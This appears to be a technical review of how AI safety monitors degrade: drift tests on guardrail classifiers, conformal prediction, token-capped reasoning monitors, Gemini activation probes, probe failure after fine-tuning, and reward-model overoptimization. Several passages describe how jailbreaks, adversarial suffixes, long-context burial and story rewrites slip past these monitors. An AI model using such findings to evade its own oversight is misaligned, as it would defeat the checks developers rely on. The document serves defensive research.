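This is a good reply for a component meant to prevent wrong decisions, but it doesn't fully justify using uncertainty scores. A dog that the network confidently labels as a cat is both unfamiliar and misclassified, so an uncertainty score fails by either standard. Testing a monitor by the new standard also requires labeled examples of the errors it will meet in use, and the developer doesn't have those labels. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a study of classifiers for brain recordings, accuracy fell almost to chance on unfamiliar inputs. Detectors built on generative models were good at finding these inputs, while confidence scores mostly reflected the classifier's uncertainty. It therefore seems sensible to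 measure how well a monitor detects both unfamiliar inputs and misclassifications, as *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) recommends, and to do so on the classifier that will be deployed. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that the particular pairing of model and detector accounted for over 20 percent of the variation in detection performance, so a good published result may not carry over to another model.

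### Shift tests on four safety classifiers

Leong tested the Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor on four safety classifiers. Two were small models based on DeBERTa, a language model designed for classification, and the other two were Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind. There were five kinds:

- harmful prompts that GPT-4o had paraphrased
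- prompts that mixed languages
- harmful requests inside long harmless texts
- jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety measures) from public collections
- prompts with an attack suffix, a string of characters optimized to fool a classifier

With 20 random seeds and windows of 100 or 200 scores, this made 4 × 5 × 20 × 2 = 800 combinations. The table gives the average delay, counted in prompts after the change.

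| Classifier | Paraphrases | Mixed languages | Long texts | Public jailbreaks | Attack suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

The monitor detected the change in 694 of the 800 combinations, or 86.8 percent, with an average delay of 39.7 prompts for the shorter window. An alarm counted as a detection only if it came after the change and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream without a change. The monitor eventually raised an alarm on all 800 streams, so the other 106 cases were false alarms rather than missed changes. It was slowest to detect paraphrases with ShieldGemma and attack suffixes with DeBERTa, so results for one classifier don't reliably predict results for another.

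Leong warns that the new prompts were mostly harmful while the reference prompts were all harmless. The 86.8 percent therefore measures how well the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, and the study did not test whether it detects lost accuracy. Even a perfect classifier would set off the alarm very quickly, because it would score every harmful prompt near 1. Some of the new prompts also didn't match their labels. The software cut each text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless wording in 200 of the 300 long texts, and some of GPT-4o's paraphrases were actually refusals.

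A smaller experiment came closer to a real loss of accuracy. Leong used 22 prompts with attack suffixes that had fooled DeBERTa. DeBERTa scored most of them at about 0.01, like harmless prompts, and its monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. This is partly because 22 prompts can shift a window of 100 scores only so far. Llama Guard gave most of the same prompts high scores, and its monitor still raised an alarm in only 14 of 40 runs. A successful attack also makes harmful prompts score like harmless ones, which removes the signal the monitor needs.

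Comparing two classifiers worked better against such attacks. Llama Guard disagreed with DeBERTa strongly enough to flag 37 of the 49 prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe after an attack. But an attacker who can optimize against both classifiers can also defeat this check. In a test with two versions of DeBERTa, such an attack succeeded on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally scored as unsafe.

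### False alarms on mixed traffic

The reference prompts in the main experiment all came from one dataset, while real users ask for code, stories and much else. When Leong ran the DeBERTa monitor on harmless prompts from five sources, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent. Recalibrating the threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6 percent. The 23.4 and 2.6 percent figures may both be too low, because Leong had first removed prompts that scored above 0.5, including 62 percent of the creative writing prompts. Calibrating this way also relies on the mix of uses staying roughly the same.

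Changes that affect only a small share of the traffic are also hard to detect. In a simulation, harmful prompts had to make up 20 percent of the traffic before the monitor detected them in at least 80 percent of runs. A cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a share of 4 percent but needed about 930 prompts to do it. On the mixed harmless traffic, the test's false-alarm rate reached 100 percent in one run and stayed near 6 percent in another, and Leong did not resolve the discrepancy.

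### Conformal prediction when the data shift

After an alarm, the classifier still has to make decisions without labels for the new inputs. Leong tried to control its error rate with conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels for each prompt. If the set contains exactly one label, the system uses it. Otherwise, it abstains.

Suppose we want the set to contain the correct label 80 percent of the time and have nine labeled prompts for calibration. A label's score is 1 minus the probability the classifier gives it. The scores of the nine correct labels, in increasing order, might be 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60. The cutoff is the score at rank 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, which is 0.35. For a new prompt, the set includes every label whose score is at most 0.35.

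If the classifier gives a new prompt a 90 percent probability of being unsafe, the label "unsafe" has a value of 0.1 and "safe" has a value of 0.9, so the set contains only "unsafe". At 50 percent, neither label qualifies for the set, so the system abstains.

The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier. If the new prompt comes from the same distribution as the nine calibration prompts, the value for its correct label is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so it has an 80 percent chance of being among the lowest eight. This reasoning fails if the distribution shifts, because a new kind of prompt may tend to have high values.

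The weighted version tries to repair it by giving more weight to calibration prompts of a kind that has become more common:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

If mixed-language prompts grow from 10 to 40 percent of traffic, each mixed-language prompt in the calibration set gets a weight of 40/10, or 4, and each of the others gets 60/90, or about 0.67. The cutoff is then roughly the value below which 80 percent of the total weight lies. This restores the guarantee if the weights are accurate and the correct label for any given prompt has not changed.

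Nobody knows these ratios for ordinary text, so Leong estimated them with a simple classifier trained to distinguish old prompts from new ones by their internal representations. If the classifier gives a calibration prompt an 80 percent probability of being new, the estimated weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. But each representation contained between 768 and 4,096 numbers, and the calibration set had only 300 prompts, so the classifier could separate the two groups perfectly. It then gave every calibration prompt almost no chance of being new, and every weight fell to the minimum of 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, the effect was practically the same as using no weights.

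This happened for three of the four classifiers. The table gives the percentage of paraphrased prompts for which the set contained the correct label. The target was 90 percent.

| Classifier | Before the shift | After, unweighted | After, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

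The collapse produced no error message, and a common diagnostic can make it look like a success. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², estimates how many examples the weighted result depends on, so engineers usually want it to be high. With 300 equal weights, it reaches its maximum of 300.

Compressing each representation to 32 numbers before estimating the weights fixed much of the problem. On the public jailbreaks, coverage (the share of sets containing the correct label) rose from 55.5 to 88.5 percent for Llama Guard and from 69 to 89.5 percent for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again.

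These gains are hard to interpret. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the labels changed along with the wording, and the theory behind the weights doesn't cover that. Leong also did not measure how often the system abstained, which matters because a system that always returned both labels would reach 100 percent coverage without classifying any prompt.

Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) used conformal prediction to recognize unfamiliar patients. Their sepsis model, described in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, marks such cases as "indeterminate" instead of giving a risk score.

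### Monitors that ran out of tokens

A monitor can also stop working because of a limit on its output. Developers sometimes score prompts with a reasoning model, which produces hidden reasoning before it answers. To save money, they cap the number of tokens (pieces of words) it may generate. Leong tested three such models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 prompts each, with a cap of 16 tokens. None of them returned a valid score, because they used all 16 tokens on reasoning and their answers were empty. With 500 tokens, the same models separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly.

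Leong's software scored an empty answer as 1.0, meaning unsafe, so 12 of 31 models in an early test seemed to rate every prompt as dangerous. Leong at first suspected that the models' training was the cause. This default fails closed. Scoring an empty answer as safe would fail open, though Leong presents this only as a hypothetical case.

Testing the token cap only on simple harmless prompts can miss failures on harmful ones. For o3 to give a valid score half the time, simple harmless prompts needed a cap of about 46 tokens, while harmful prompts with attack suffixes needed about 117. At a cap of 80 tokens, the fitted curve predicts valid scores for more than 99 percent of the harmless prompts, but o3 returned one for only 13 percent of the harmful prompts. The harmful prompts were also longer, so the comparison doesn't show that harmfulness itself caused the difference. The remedy is to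 record an empty answer as a failure to score.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state. It takes very little compute to run because the language model computes that state anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. They kept the monitored model the same and tested the probes on several kinds of prompt that were missing or underrepresented in the probes' training data.

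Long prompts caused the worst failures. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long test prompts had up to about a million, mostly computer code with a harmful request somewhere in it. The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score +5 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is +2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is almost exactly −1, about the same as for a prompt with no harmful request. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but the rest of a very long prompt can still dilute the signal.

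Kramár and colleagues designed probes to detect a strong signal anywhere in the prompt. One, called MultiMax, uses the highest-scoring token for each of several learned patterns. The probe they selected for further tests averages over windows of 10 tokens and takes the highest result. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to search for other designs.

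| Classifier | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Missed multi-turn attacks | Missed known jailbreaks | Missed rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (average) | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Selected window probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
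| AlphaEvolve probe | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts and changing the design both fixed the failure on long inputs. The training was 22 times as expensive, because the internal states for long prompts don't fit in the accelerators' memory. Taking the maximum over tokens risks false alarms, since a longer prompt has more harmless tokens that could score high. One version of MultiMax caught every long attack but raised false alarms on 44 percent of long harmless prompts.

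A single summary figure can hide a classifier's failure on one kind of input. Kramár and colleagues compared classifiers by a weighted error that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as missed attacks, which is reasonable when attacks are rare. The attention probe missed 88 percent of long attacks and the selected probe missed 3 percent, but their weighted errors were close, at 3.5 and 2.6 percent.

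The new designs helped much less with other changes. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks that took place over several turns, although its training data included such conversations. It also missed 42 percent of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

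Combining a probe with a language model gave the best results, with a lower error than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8 percent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination can't help when the probe is confidently wrong, as the averaging probe would be about a short request buried in a million tokens of code. A program could easily count the tokens before the probe runs and send any prompt longer than the tested range to another classifier, but no check this simple would detect an attack disguised as a story.

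Google has since deployed probes based on these findings in versions of Gemini that the public uses.

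## Activation probes when the language model is updated

Google DeepMind's tests varied the prompts but kept the language model fixed. A developer can also fine-tune or replace the model and keep the old activation probe. Even if users send exactly the same prompts as before, the new model represents them differently from the model the probe was trained on. A test of the prompts' wording would not detect this change.

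### What a probe learns from one model

At each of its layers, a language model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. To train a linear probe, engineers run labeled harmful and harmless prompts through the model, record the activations at one layer and usually average them over the tokens. This gives one vector x for each prompt. Logistic regression then finds the weights w and the offset b that best separate the two groups, and the probe's score is

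s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes detected requests about biological weapons roughly as well as a separate classifier 2 percent the size of the main model.

The engineers then choose a threshold by scoring harmless prompts that they did not use for training. With 1,000 such prompts, a threshold at about the tenth-highest score makes the probe flag 1 percent of them. Some developers aim for a lower rate. The probe thresholds in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) led to refusals on only 0.1 percent of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

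A probe's weights and threshold both depend on the old model's activations. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, harmless prompts average (0, 0), harmful ones average (2, 0), and the probe uses only the first number. If an update rotates the activations by 30 degrees, the harmful average moves to about (1.73, 1). The gap in the first number shrinks from 2 to 1.73, so the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones less reliably, and its AUROC falls. If the update instead adds 0.5 to the first number for every prompt, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but more harmless prompts reach the threshold.

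### Large AUROC drops after fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged to updated versions. The four monitors detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests among safe ones that only sound unsafe (the "refusal-compliance" monitor).

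Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The other seven were forms of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights. Developers can keep these weights separate or merge them into the model, and QLoRA trains them on top of a quantized model. With six layers and five training samples for each probe, Duan had results for 2,520 combinations, or cells. A large drop means AUROC fell by at least 0.05.

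| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, 8-bit or 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization adjusted to activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

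Large drops occurred in almost exactly the same cells whether the LoRA weights were merged or kept separate, so how a developer serves the new weights hardly matters. Duan suggests that quantization does little harm because it is meant to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning is not.

The 43 to 54 percent range doesn't measure the chance that a deployed monitor would break, because many cells differ only in the layer or the training sample, and a developer would normally choose a layer where the probe works well. The results also varied greatly between monitors. The next table covers all twelve updates, including quantization.

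| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Large drops | Median change in share caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | −11.7 points |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | 7.9% | −3.3 points |

The personal-information monitor may have done worst partly because two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model to remove such information from text. AUROC can understate a loss in detection. The high-stakes monitor's median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of high-stakes cases it caught at a 1 percent false-positive rate typically fell by 11.7 percentage points.

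There is good evidence that, in most cases, fine-tuning moved the information the probe needed without erasing it. When Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells, the new probes recovered a median of 98.1 percent of the lost AUROC. Mapping the new activations back to the old ones also restored the original probes' performance, while random maps made it worse.

Duan also tried to predict which cells would degrade, using facts known before anyone tests the updated model, such as the layer and the probe's original accuracy. For kinds of update the predictor had not seen, its ranking correlated at 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. When the language model itself was new, the predictor did little better than such tables. Duan recommends using the predictions to decide which probes to test first, not to replace testing.

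### Studies that disagree about AUROC

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports similar losses in two Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on examples of refusals, where the AUROC of ordinary probes fell by about 0.05 to 0.10. The paper also tests "anchored" probes, which describe each prompt by the angles between its activations and those of a fixed set of reference prompts. Fine-tuning disturbed these angles less than the activations themselves, and the AUROC of anchored probes fell by about 0.03 to 0.04 on the smaller model and at most about 0.01 on the larger.

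But *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found almost no loss in performance. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, one tuned to follow instructions and one trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the change in AUROC was between −0.011 and +0.027. The angle also poorly predicted which probes still worked.

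The disagreement may come partly from which prompt tokens the probes read. Duan used only the last token, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight. In another study, described below, AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 for probes that averaged over many tokens, but fell by 0.048 for one that read only the last position. The probes also differed in layer and other settings, so this comparison can't show whether the choice of tokens caused the difference.

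Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report a much larger failure. They simulated updates by adding random noise to the embeddings (summary vectors of a text) that a toxicity classifier reads. The classifier's AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Noise can move a score far onto the wrong side of the decision boundary, which makes the classifier confident in a wrong answer. Its confidence was above 0.8 on 72 percent of its errors, so a developer who watched only confidence could easily miss the failure.

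This is weak evidence about real updates. Sahoo and colleagues say the noise rotated each embedding by about 1 degree, but their formula for random noise gives about 31 degrees. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates produces noise of total length about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, compared with an embedding length of 1. The noise also differed for every text, which scrambles the texts' order, while a real update tends to move similar texts in similar ways. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently and list the size of real drift among the unknowns.

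### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

After a language model is updated, a probe's old threshold may no longer flag the intended 1 percent of harmless prompts, even if its AUROC doesn't change. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested this in 18 comparisons, covering 16 updates between publicly available models, two of which they tested on two datasets. They trained each probe on the older model, set its threshold for a 1 percent false-positive rate, and applied both unchanged to the newer model. They counted a probe as failing closed if its false-positive rate at least doubled, and as failing open if the rate fell to half or less.

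| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71%, 90% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
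| Tulu 3 8B, last training step | 0.9 | 83%, 81% | 0.987, 0.987 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the worst case, the Mistral update in the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. (The factor of 17.4 is higher than the ratio of these two figures because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the prompts.) On a service with 100,000 harmless prompts a day, that would mean about 15,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. The probe also caught twice as many harmful prompts, so a developer who looked only at detection would have thought the probe had improved. At one of the model's middle layers, the probe went from flagging 5 percent of safe but alarming prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", to flagging 48 percent.

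The last row is the only case that failed open. The probe missed far more harmful prompts after the update, but its AUROC fell by only 0.004. That update also changed some of the model's settings, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

Ten of the 18 comparisons failed closed, and AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes needed attention. Tsatsos's results are similar. At their default thresholds, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful when run on the original models, and 38 to 68 percent when run on the reasoning models.

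Ten in 18 is not a general failure rate, because eight of the ten came from a first group of nine comparisons. Most of these compared a base model with the instruct model made from it, and both received the prompt as raw text. In the second group, which Shire and Kim selected by a rule fixed beforehand, two failed closed and one failed open. Most of those updates started from instruct models, which received prompts in their usual chat format. The groups therefore differed in both prompt format and type of update, and the study can't separate the two effects.

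### How the mean and spread move the false-positive rate

Suppose a probe's scores on harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1 percent of them. If an update to the language model changes the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the same threshold is only (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.525 standard deviations above the mean, so the probe flags about 6.4 percent of harmless prompts.

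If the scores of harmful prompts change in the same way, every score x becomes 0.5 + 1.2x, so their order and the AUROC stay the same. The table also includes harmful prompts whose scores originally had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and an update that lowers the scores instead.

| Every score x becomes | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (no update) | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 |
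| 0.5 + 1.2x | 6.4% | 93% | 0.98 |
| −0.5 + 0.8x | 0.02% | 30% | 0.98 |

Such changes have a larger proportional effect on the false-positive rate when the threshold is strict. The update in the second row multiplies the rate by 3.4 if it starts at 5 percent, by 6.4 if it starts at 1 percent and by about 15 if it starts at 0.1 percent. The worst Mistral update also raised the rate by an average of 17 times at the 1 percent threshold but only 5 times at the 5 percent threshold.

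Shire and Kim tested whether the mean and the spread are enough to explain what happened to real probes. In their two-moment model, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values afterwards. The model changes each old score x to

μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the results reach the old threshold. It doesn't assume a normal distribution, because it starts from the real scores. In the second group of updates, including other layers of the same models, it came within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 57 of 63 cases. Many of those rates had hardly moved, which made them easy to match. Among the 22 that had clearly moved, the model succeeded in 17, while a version that used only the mean succeeded in 9. Both versions need scores from the updated model, so they explain a change after the fact and can't forecast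 it.

The kind of fine-tuning mattered more than the amount. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a Mistral model on general instructions and on two sets of safety data. The threshold missed its target by 5 to 7 times as much with safety data as with general instructions, on a logarithmic scale. The error was larger after 25 training steps than after 100 or 400, so a developer can't assume that a brief fine-tune is harmless. However, they ran each kind of training only once.

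Safety training appears to move harmless prompts towards the side that the probe associates with harm. At one layer, 25 steps on one of the safety sets moved the average harmless prompt by 51 standardized units, of which about 4 percent, or about 2 units, was in the probe's direction. General training moved the average by 29 units, with almost none of it in the probe's direction. For the same reason, overall measures of similarity between two models are a poor guide to whether the probe's threshold still works. On one such measure, where 1 means identical, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 scored at least 0.99 at every layer tested, yet the false-positive rate tripled.

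### Which checks find the damage

A model update is easier to test for than a change in users' prompts. The old test prompts keep their labels, so a developer who knows about the update can run them through the new model the same day. Choosing what to measure is the difficult part.

Shire and Kim compared several checks at 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from their first group. They counted a combination as damaged if the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. On average, about 103 were damaged and 53 were sound.

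| Check | Damaged cells caught | Sound cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by at least 0.05, or to below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on harmless scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored harmless prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The AUROC rule almost never raises an alarm, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and ignores the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues use a version that concentrates on false-positive rates between 0.1 and 10 percent, because ordinary AUROC is unreliable in that range. Their version is better for comparing classifiers, but it would miss this problem for the same reason.

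The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, described earlier for changing inputs, has the opposite weakness. It reacts to any change in the scores, including changes that hardly affect the threshold. If all harmless scores rise by 0.2 standard deviations, the largest gap between the two distributions is 0.08. With 1,000 scores in each sample, a gap above about 0.06 is statistically significant. But the false-positive rate rises only from 1 to 1.7 percent, which Shire and Kim would count as sound.

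To calculate the estimated rate, the developer runs stored harmless prompts through the new model and finds the mean and standard deviation of their scores. The developer then uses a normal distribution with these values to estimate the share of scores above the threshold. The check raises an alarm if this share is at least twice, or at most half, the share estimated in the same way from the old scores. In the example above, the share rises from 1.0 to 6.4 percent, so the check would raise an alarm.

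Counting the stored prompts above the threshold works about as well. The count is noisy because only about 10 of 1,000 prompts should be above the threshold, and chance can easily make it 7 or 13. The estimate uses all 1,000 scores but can be wrong if the highest scores don't follow a normal distribution. Both checks worked better on some updates than on others. After one Qwen update, the estimate missed about two of the three damaged layers.

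### Repairing the threshold or the probe

The simplest repair is to run the stored harmless prompts through the new model and choose a new threshold from the probe's scores on them. In all nine comparisons in Shire and Kim's first group, this brought the false-positive rate to within 2 percent of its target on average. It works only if the developer kept the prompts themselves, not just their scores, and if those prompts still resemble the harmless ones that users send.

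A new threshold can't make the probe better at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. After the worst Mistral update, a new threshold brought the false-positive rate back to 1 percent, but the probe then caught 35 percent of harmful prompts, down from 40 percent before the update. If AUROC has fallen below 0.70, as in some of Duan's results, even a correct threshold would probably leave most harmful prompts undetected.

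Taking the new reference values from live traffic is riskier. Before scoring an activation, a probe usually subtracts the average activation over its training prompts. Half of Shire and Kim's training prompts were harmful, so this average lay between the harmful and harmless groups. When they recomputed it from traffic that was 99 percent harmless, harmless prompts moved to the middle of the scale and the false-positive rate rose to between 5 and 24 times its target. Setting the threshold to flag the same fraction of traffic as before worked as long as 1 percent of prompts were harmful. When that share rose to 5 percent, most of the flagged prompts were harmful, but the fraction flagged was too small to include them all, and the probe caught only 21 to 32 percent of harmful prompts.

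Realignment changes the activations instead of the threshold. The developer runs the same unlabeled prompts through the old and new models, fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and then runs the unchanged probe on the mapped activations. Duan tried this on 216 cells, of which 111 needed repair. In all 111, realignment either recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70.

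Shire and Kim judged realignment by the false-positive rate at the old threshold. They tried two kinds of map on 27 cases, nine from each of the two groups of released models and nine from their own fine-tuning. AUROC stayed high in every case, but the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with a map fitted by ridge regression, and in 13 with a map that could only rotate or reflect the activations.

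These results are compatible, because a map can restore the order of the scores without restoring their values. For example, realignment might return the harmless scores to a mean of 0 but leave their standard deviation at 0.85 instead of 1. AUROC would be unaffected if the harmful scores shrank in the same way, but the false-positive rate at a threshold of 2.33 would fall from 1 to 0.3 percent. A developer could therefore use realignment to recover a lost ranking and then set a new threshold on the mapped scores.

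All of these methods assume an honest update and untampered reference data, and a party that controls either can defeat some of the checks.

### Small models and missing production data

Shire and Kim studied models with up to 9 billion parameters, and Duan studied models with about 2 and 7 billion. Tsatsos tested models with up to 32 billion but measured mainly AUROC. All of these models are open, and nobody has published a similar test on the much larger models that leading companies deploy. With only one case of failing open, we also can't tell how common it is.

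None of these papers documents a deployed probe that failed after an update. Shire and Kim say they assume that the developer leaves the probe and threshold unchanged. Google trains both Gemini and its probes, so it can test and refit the probes before each release. An outside auditor, or a company that builds on another developer's model, is more likely to keep an old probe, because retraining requires new activations and access to labeled prompts.

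## Reward models under optimization

Developers shift a reward model's inputs by using it, whereas an activation probe becomes unreliable when somebody changes the language model for other reasons. Developers train a language model to get high scores, or select its highest-scoring answers, and either way the answers become less like those the reward model learned from. The harder they optimize, the greater this difference becomes.

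### Learning a score from comparisons

Developers usually start with a language model that they have fine-tuned on example answers. This starting model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a person picks the better one. The reward model is typically another language model that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. To learn from the choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

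P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

They then adjust the reward model to make the following loss small on average, where y_w is the answer the person chose and y_l the one they rejected:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the chosen answer scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the model assigns the person's choice a probability of 73 percent, and the loss is 0.31. If the person had chosen the other answer, the loss would be 1.31. The loss is computed only on answers in the dataset, so it doesn't directly constrain the scores of answers unlike them.

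Developers can use the scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers repeatedly adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out from training. This assumes that the answers the model will later score come from the same distribution as the answers in those comparisons. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in reinforcement learning, this assumption typically holds only for the first update.

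Optimization also selects for the reward model's mistakes, because an answer can score highly either by being good or by being overrated. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Then answers that score 4 points above average are only 2 points better than the average answer, on average. Optimization would be less useful than it looks in this case, but not harmful, because higher-scoring answers would still be better on average.

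### When the true reward starts to fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that true reward eventually falls under optimization. Human judgments would have been too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and defined its score as the true reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90 percent of the pairs. They then optimized against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

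They measured how far optimization had moved the language model by its KL divergence from the starting model. This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. For best-of-n sampling it is about log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score, measured from the starting model's average, follows

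R = d(a − bd)

The constant a sets the initial gain from optimization, and b sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. The peak is at d = a/(2b), where the slope a − 2bd is zero. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, chosen for easy arithmetic, the law gives the following.

| d | KL divergence | Answers to choose from (n) | True reward R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
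| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

At d = 4, the answer that the proxy scores highest out of 24 million is no better than a random one. The lapse is silent because the proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score would see steady progress even after true quality has peaked.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it also fit results up to 60,000 that they hadn't used to choose it. They blame the decline mainly on answers outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons had learned almost nothing.

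For reinforcement learning, a different formula fit better:

R = d(a − b log d)

Reinforcement learning also moves the model much further in KL divergence than best-of-n sampling does for the same improvement, so a KL limit that a developer finds with best-of-n sampling doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the language model directly on preference pairs, so leaving out the separate reward model does not remove overoptimization.

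### How much optimization the data can support

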